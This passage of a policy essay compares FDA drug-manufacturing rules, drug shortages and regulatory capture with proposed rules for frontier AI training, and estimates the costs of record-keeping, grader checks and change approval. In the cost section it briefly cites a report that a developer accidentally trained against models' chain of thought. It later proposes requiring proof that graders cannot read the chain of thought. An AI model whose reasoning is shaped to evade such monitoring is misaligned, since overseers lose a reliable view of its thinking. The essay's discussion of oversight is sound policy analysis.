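Easing one reporting requirement can also add to another. When the FDA moved some changes out of formal applications and into annual reports, companies worried that they would have to submit information they had previously only kept on file (Pink Sheet's *CMC Reporting Changes Could Mean Fewer Supplements, But Bulkier Annual Reports*).

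### Rules that aged

The FDA found its own rules hard to change. It proposed the 1996 amendments partly because technology had created situations the existing rules were not written for. It received about 1,500 comments from 116 companies, consultants, trade associations and others. About 298 concerned the new section on process validation, and they were so varied that the agency decided the section had failed to clarify anything. About 102 others concerned changes to sampling and testing during production, including how to sample a powder blend. Most of these questioned the need for more rules, since firms already had to take representative samples.

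The FDA then changed its whole approach to manufacturing quality. In *Current Good Manufacturing Practice; Amendment of Certain Requirements For Finished Pharmaceuticals; Withdrawal* (2007), it withdrew the proposal more than eleven years after publishing it, and decided to revise the rules a little at a time instead. According to The Gold Sheet's *Rule is First Step in FDA Effort to Rescue GMPs*, the first revision removed references to asbestos and to some working practices from before automation.

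The delay did less damage than it might have, because the 1978 rules were general enough for the FDA to reinterpret them through guidance. The 2011 guidance changed what validation meant without adding a section to the rules. Detailed rules would have become outdated much sooner. Eleven years is longer than the time since researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

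### Old injectables and drug shortages

A drug can disappear from hospitals when maintaining quality is expensive and the drug's price is low. Old generic injectables are the usual example. A sterile factory is expensive to maintain whatever its products sell for, and hospitals buy mainly on price because they can't tell which manufacturer is more reliable. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to replace ageing equipment. When a production line fails, or inspectors find serious faults, competitors can't quickly make up the lost supply because they have to validate any new capacity and get it approved.

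The FDA gives a similar account. A task force led by the agency reported in 2019 that, of 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017, 62% did so after manufacturing or quality problems. It identified three root causes: older drugs earned too little, the market did not reward manufacturers for mature quality systems, and logistical and regulatory obstacles made it hard to recover from a disruption. By including regulatory obstacles, the task force conceded that approval requirements are part of the problem.

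Ali Yurukoglu, Eli Liebman and David Ridley studied a 2005 change that cut what Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, paid for many injected drugs. Shortages rose more for drugs that relied more heavily on Medicare patients, which supports the claim that low prices contribute to shortages. Christopher Stomberg pointed out that shortages of tablets and creams rose over much the same years, so causes specific to injected drugs could not explain the whole increase. Stomberg put more weight on stricter FDA oversight of factories.

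Both explanations can be right, since stricter enforcement raises manufacturers' costs and lower prices leave them less money to cover those costs. But relaxing enforcement would be dangerous. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found torn and shredded records at an Indian factory owned by Intas, which supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug. The factory stopped production, and by the following spring American hospitals were running short. The FDA could hardly have ignored what it found, but patients would have suffered less if buyers had been willing to pay for a second reliable supplier.

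### What the same duties would cost in AI training

There are few published figures on what validation costs AI developers. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood's researchers guessed that noticing the grading error would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. At an assumed $250 an hour, that is about $1,000 and $20,000 respectively.

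These are outsiders' guesses, and they leave out upkeep and the difficulty of getting many teams to use the same check. The dispute over supplements shows that an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But a check that cost $200,000 would still be cheap compared with a training run.

The cost of a training run also has to be estimated. *Certified Safe* set its threshold for the largest models at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of that size takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs roughly $140 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 GPUs, and each hour they all sit idle costs about $64,000.

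The table applies these assumptions to several possible requirements. It uses 40 interventions as an example because the K2 team rolled back its flagship 40 times. The delays are for a developer that does one thing at a time on the same GPUs.

| Requirement | Rough extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model read 30,000 grader inputs (20,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens) | $3,000 | None |
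| Write up 40 interventions, at an hour each | $10,000 | None |
| Build a check for new environments | $20,000 | None, if it is ready before the run |
| Wait an hour for approval of each intervention | $2.6 million | Under two days |
| Wait a day for approval of each intervention | $62 million | 40 days |
| Repeat the last tenth of the run six times, three with a fault and three without | $83 million | 54 days |
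| Do the whole run three times instead of once | $280 million | Six months |
| Do 59 successful runs instead of one | $8 billion | Over 14 years |

The gaps between these costs matter more than the exact dollar amounts. Newer chips would make the runs cheaper, and many frontier models probably use more computing than this. Either way, keeping records and checking graders costs almost nothing compared with training, while proving consistency by repeating runs could cost more than the model is worth.

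The cost of exact repeatability falls in between. If it slowed the whole run by 18%, the largest slowdown Xin and colleagues measured for a step of RL, it would add about $25 million. A fivefold slowdown like Open-1B's would add more than $550 million.

How much change control burdens a developer depends almost entirely on how long its engineers wait for approval. An hour's wait for an on-call reviewer would be manageable. A wait of six months, which the FDA's economists assumed for a major change, would be ruinous even if the developer found other work for its GPUs. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two months after it amended the system card for Opus 4.5, so it could release its next model before a regulator had approved a change to the current one.

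A developer could avoid most of the waiting by agreeing in advance on what engineers may do without asking, much as drug makers do with protocols for future changes. Open-1B had such a rule for skipping steps, and a similar one could cover routine rollbacks. New graders and environments would still need a check before use in the run, but developers usually build those ahead of time, while the GPUs are busy with something else.

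## Whether the rules came to serve the large firms

Large manufacturers can gain from an expensive rule if their smaller competitors struggle to pay for it. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who uses the term more loosely, for any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a manufacturer giving an inspector good advice, so the narrower meaning is more useful.

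A drug regulator could come to serve large firms in four ways. Its rules could drive smaller rivals out of business. It could depend on large firms for its knowledge of manufacturing, or for medicines that nobody else could supply. Firms could also bribe its staff.

### Smaller rivals

Much of the cost of validation does not depend on how much of a drug a firm produces. A study that costs $100,000 adds one cent to each tablet if the firm makes 10 million of them, and a hundredth of a cent if it makes a billion. This gave small firms good reason to oppose the 1978 rule more strongly than large ones did, and Richard Williams good reason to think strict enforcement suited Richardson-Merrell.

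The law also required the most change from the firms that were furthest behind. The FDA explained in 1978 that Congress, worried about uneven and sometimes unacceptable quality, had wanted to raise every manufacturer to the level of good practice already current in the industry. The law would have had this effect whether it was meant purely to protect patients or designed by the leading firms to hurt their competitors.

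No one seems to have counted the manufacturers that closed because of the 1963 or 1978 rules. Such a count would be ambiguous evidence that the rules served the large firms, because FDA officials intended their year-long inspections to close firms that could not comply. Patients also lose little when a firm that keeps no batch records stops making drugs.

The closest measurements cover FDA regulation as a whole. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used trends in British research productivity as a control and estimated that FDA rules greatly reduced the productivity of smaller American drug companies, while the largest apparently benefited. But from 1962 companies also had to prove that new drugs worked, so manufacturing rules may explain little of the difference. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device,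 new technologies of those types increased relative to other types, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is good evidence that regulation can hold small firms back, but it too concerns the cost of approval.

China tightened its GMP rules in March 2011, when it had more than 5,000 drug companies. Lawyers at Bird & Bird expected higher manufacturing costs to help large companies and put many small ones out of business, according to Pharmafile's *China's new GMP rules will lead to industry consolidation* (2011). By the late 2010s the ten largest manufacturers still had only about 11% of the market, so any consolidation was limited.

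Small firms can also survive by paying a contract manufacturer to handle compliance. When the FDA began enforcing GMP for dietary supplements, some in the industry doubted that small and medium-sized firms could keep making their own products, and contract manufacturers benefited, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *GMPs Send Smaller Supplement Firms Into Contract Manufacturers' Arms*.

### When a firm sets the standard

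In the winter of 1968–69, Abbott found more hairline cracks than usual in the necks of intravenous fluid bottles at its North Chicago plant. These cracks could open far enough to let in air and contaminate the fluid. The FDA learned of the problem in April, when an inspector noticed Abbott staff examining bottles by eye at a warehouse in Oregon. Abbott recalled 70 products in June. According to the GAO, FDA investigators thought contamination had definitely or probably played a part in 12 of the 33 adverse reactions that hospitals and others reported.

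The FDA's Chicago office wanted to seize some of the fluids and seek an injunction. Its inspectors had found that the production line ran too fast for proper checks and that Abbott had no specification for defects in its glass. Headquarters did not agree to the seizure and called Abbott to a hearing instead. An FDA employee who knew about glass then re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the defects were not critical. The only remaining question was whether Abbott's methods of buying and inspecting glass met the GMP rules. Abbott repeatedly claimed to set the industry's standards for this. The FDA did not have enough evidence to refute the claim and took no further action.

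Abbott won partly because the FDA's own expert had already weakened the case, not only because the company asserted its authority. But a regulator that doesn't know what other firms do will struggle to enforce a rule requiring "current" good practice against a firm that says it defines that practice.

By 1978 the FDA was in a stronger position. It had decided that it could require a practice even if few firms followed it. It could also draw on more than 1,200 recalls and about 20,000 inspections of plants making human drugs since late 1974, and its inspectors had seen inside more of these plants than any manufacturer had.

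For validation, however, the large firms did much of the early work. James Agalloco had to set up validation at a major drug company in 1980 and often told colleagues, "We're making it up as we go along." He and a superior started a discussion group that grew to more than 20 firms, including almost every major one east of the Mississippi. Agalloco writes in *Change for Good, Be a Disrupter!* that these firms largely established the discipline before regulators published any guidance.

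Agalloco also took part in a trade association's work on computers. In 1985 the association recommended that firms validate a computer system throughout its life, from design onwards. Agalloco says the FDA first formally acknowledged the value of this idea in 2008.

This is a participant's proud recollection, and it probably understates the FDA's role. In 1978 the agency had already instructed its inspectors to look for evidence from process development and repeated production runs. Still, firms that ran factories were well placed to work out the details, and there is no sign that the group meant to harm anyone. But small manufacturers later had to meet expectations that large ones had developed for their own plants.

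### When nobody else can supply the product

In 1971 Abbott was one of four companies that made nearly all of America's large-volume fluids. By 12 March, officials knew that microbes in Abbott's bottle caps could easily get into the fluid. They decided to embargo the fluids except for emergency needs, but the next day they told hospitals that the fluids were too important to withdraw before replacements arrived. They were unsure whether every hospital could get replacements immediately, so they recommended precautions in the meantime.

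On 19 March the director of the CDC told the FDA that the warnings had made little difference and that Abbott's competitors had enough stock. The FDA asked for a recall three days later. Some patients may have caught infections during the nine days between the public warning and the recall, although a sudden shortage of intravenous fluids could also have killed people. The decision to wait was defensible, but the FDA had relied on a guess about supply until the CDC's director, whose agency had no power to regulate the fluids, challenged it.

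Such dependence is common. Economists found that 40% of generic drugs had only one manufacturer by 2016, RAPS reported. A regulator who acts against such a manufacturer may also be blamed for the resulting shortage. Crowell & Moring's *Congressional Report Critical of FDA Enforcement Protocol* describes a House staff report that attributed rising shortages partly to the FDA's more aggressive enforcement.

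### Bribes for a faster review

The generic drug scandal of 1988–89 was mainly about approvals. James Ritz, one of the investigators, explained in an oral history for the FDA (2001) that the first company to win approval for a generic version of a drug gets most of the generic market. FDA chemists were supposed to review applications in the order they arrived, but supervisory chemist Charles Chang and others changed the order and gave some companies' applications to faster reviewers.

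Chang took almost $78,000 from company executives, including $23,000 in cash from Dilip Shah, the head of Quad, according to Pink Sheet. Chang pleaded guilty and received a year of work release, a $10,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service. Two other chemists, Walter Kletch and David Brancato, served 30 days of work release each. Some of those who paid received harsher sentences. Mohammed Azeem, a consultant to another company, got six months in prison for paying five or six FDA employees, Pink Sheet reported. Shah got 60 days of work release, a suspended prison sentence and a $250,000 fine, according to Pink Sheet's *PARQUAD FINED OVER 400000 FOR ILLEGAL GRATUITIES*.

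A competitor exposed the scheme. Ritz recalled that someone acting for Mylan, another large generic drug maker, told the FDA that companies seemed to be paying off a reviewer. When the agency did nothing, the complainants went to Congress. FDA investigators had looked into the division's close relationship with the industry earlier, around 1980, but Ritz thought the agency had "glossed over it".

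The FDA then sent inspectors to the 30 largest generic drug makers. Ritz remembered problems at every one, though he could not say that all had committed fraud. When tablets crumbled in the press, some firms ground them up, added more binder and pressed them again, which could change how the body absorbed the drug. Some showed inspectors one batch record and hid the pages recording what they had done. Bolar, the industry's leading company, had substituted a brand-name blood pressure drug for its own during testing. It agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pharmaceutical Firm to Pay Huge Fines* (1991). By Ritz's count, the investigations led to about 140 prosecutions of individuals and 35 of firms. Five of the people charged were FDA employees.

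Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner, blamed generic companies for putting "tremendous pressure" on reviewers after a 1984 law made approval easier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DRUG BUREAU CHIEF DEFENDS FDA ON PAYOFFS* (1989). Ritz partly blamed the government, which had cut the FDA's staff while applications were increasing. The increase in applications suggests that the 1978 manufacturing rules had done little to keep new generic drugs off the market.

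In 1992 Congress gave the FDA power to ban people convicted of such crimes from the drug industry. The agency says it had banned 38 people by 1997. An appeals court said the ban would cover even a cook in a drug company's cafeteria.

The bribes mostly helped some generic companies get ahead of others. They did not weaken the industry's manufacturing rules, and the large brand-name companies were not the main beneficiaries.

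### An agency that protects its reputation

A regulator may favour large firms even if nobody bribes or lobbies it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that fears that approving a dangerous drug would damage its reputation. Approval is hard to reverse, so the agency keeps collecting evidence until the benefit of approving outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. Carpenter assumed that companies had no political influence over the agency, but that patients with some diseases were better organised than others.

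Large, established companies still did better in the model. The agency knows more about a company that submits many drugs, so it can decide sooner, even if that company's safety record is worse than average. The first drugs for a disease also get approved faster than later ones, even when the later ones are better, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Large companies are more likely to be first. They can also survive a delay that would cripple a new company.

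George Stigler, the economist most associated with capture theory, advised scholars to infer a rule's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter's model shows why this is unsafe, since findings like Thomas's fit both capture and an honest agency that worries about its reputation. However, the model concerns approval and doesn't prove that reputation drove the FDA. Carpenter made the historical case in *Reputation and Power* (2010). *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises its scholarship but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators.

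The FDA did act against large firms. In 1971 it stopped Abbott from selling any fluids in screw-cap bottles, and it let sales resume in June only with a new closure and under manufacturing and testing procedures the FDA had developed. A grand jury indicted Abbott and five of its senior officials in 1973. A judge dismissed the case because the FDA and the Justice Department had generated so much prejudicial publicity, but an appeals court revived it. A captured agency would hardly have gone that far. However, the case ended in a $1,000 fine, which would not deter a large company.

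Ritz also recalled that Warner-Lambert, a major brand-name company, paid a fine of about $11 million for falsifying applications. Overall, large firms seem to have had more influence over what counted as good practice than over whether they had to follow it.

### The same pressures in AI

Frontier AI has far fewer developers than the drug industry has manufacturers. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so the expense keeps out most competitors even without regulation. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported approval rules.

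Large AI developers' support for strict rules is weak evidence of capture. A developer might want strict rules because it expects to cope with them better than its rivals, because it thinks AI is dangerous, or both. What the rules would require also matters. A rule requiring developers to prove that graders cannot read the chain of thought would have exposed errors at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Small developers would struggle more if the rules required a large compliance staff. On the rough figures given earlier, checking graders and keeping records would cost about $33,000, which is 0.02% of a $140 million training run but 3% of a $1 million one. A university team could probably afford that cost. But if a regulator required three full training runs, only the richest developers could comply.

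AI regulators are likely to depend on developers for knowledge even more than the FDA depended on drug manufacturers. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it, and those companies have their own interests. The FDA could compare thousands of factories, whereas an AI regulator would see only a few secret training pipelines. If officials used a developer's own model to read its training logs, they would depend on the developer for both the logs and the model.

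Some evidence goes against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the claim that public comments alone let companies capture regulation.

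The word "alone" matters because the study measured what commenters cited but not whose advice officials followed. It also could not cover private contacts, such as David Sacks's phone call to the president in May. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

Governments and businesses may also come to rely on particular models, as hospitals relied on Abbott's fluids. So far, such reliance has not stopped American officials from intervening. The export controls kept Anthropic's newest models offline for weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another model after a reported White House request, according to Londoño. Officials would probably have been more cautious if they had felt they could not do without these models.

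Londoño expects companies to capture any agency that vets models, and also worries that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry might also capture a central regulator and use it to protect themselves from competition with AI. The paper argues for private governance instead, but private inspectors can be captured too, particularly if developers choose and pay them.

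Weak rules can also serve large developers. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design rules carefully, but not by itself a reason to have fewer of them.

### Proposed safeguards

A threshold based on training scale would spare most small developers. The K2 flagship, made by a university team, is a useful test. It has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that implies about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations before reinforcement learning, or fewer if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This is below the threshold of 10²⁶ in *Certified Safe*. It may be above Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵, but that proposal would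 cover only developers with large AI revenue or research spending, so the K2 team might still be exempt.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its threshold might cover safe models, and recommends research into better ways to filter them out. Exempting developers with little money creates a different problem, because a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue.

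Published standards would make it harder for a large developer to claim, as Abbott did, that it sets the standard itself. They also help newcomers learn what inspectors accept. By 1978 the FDA was releasing most inspection reports promptly, apart from trade secrets and cases under investigation. But it rejected a request for template record-keeping forms because manufacturers varied so much. An AI regulator should reconsider that choice, since a free, optional template for training-run records would save small developers work. Londoño also wants Congress to set clear limits on what the regulator can do.

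Inspectors need independence from developers, and enough expertise to disagree with them. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends personnel and information security at the regulator, so that inspectors can see trade secrets without leaking them to competitors. The generic drug scandal suggests that any regulator testing models before release should also publish the order in which it receives them and assign evaluators at random. A few weeks' lead could be worth a great deal to a developer, and these steps would make it much harder for an official to sell a faster review unnoticed.
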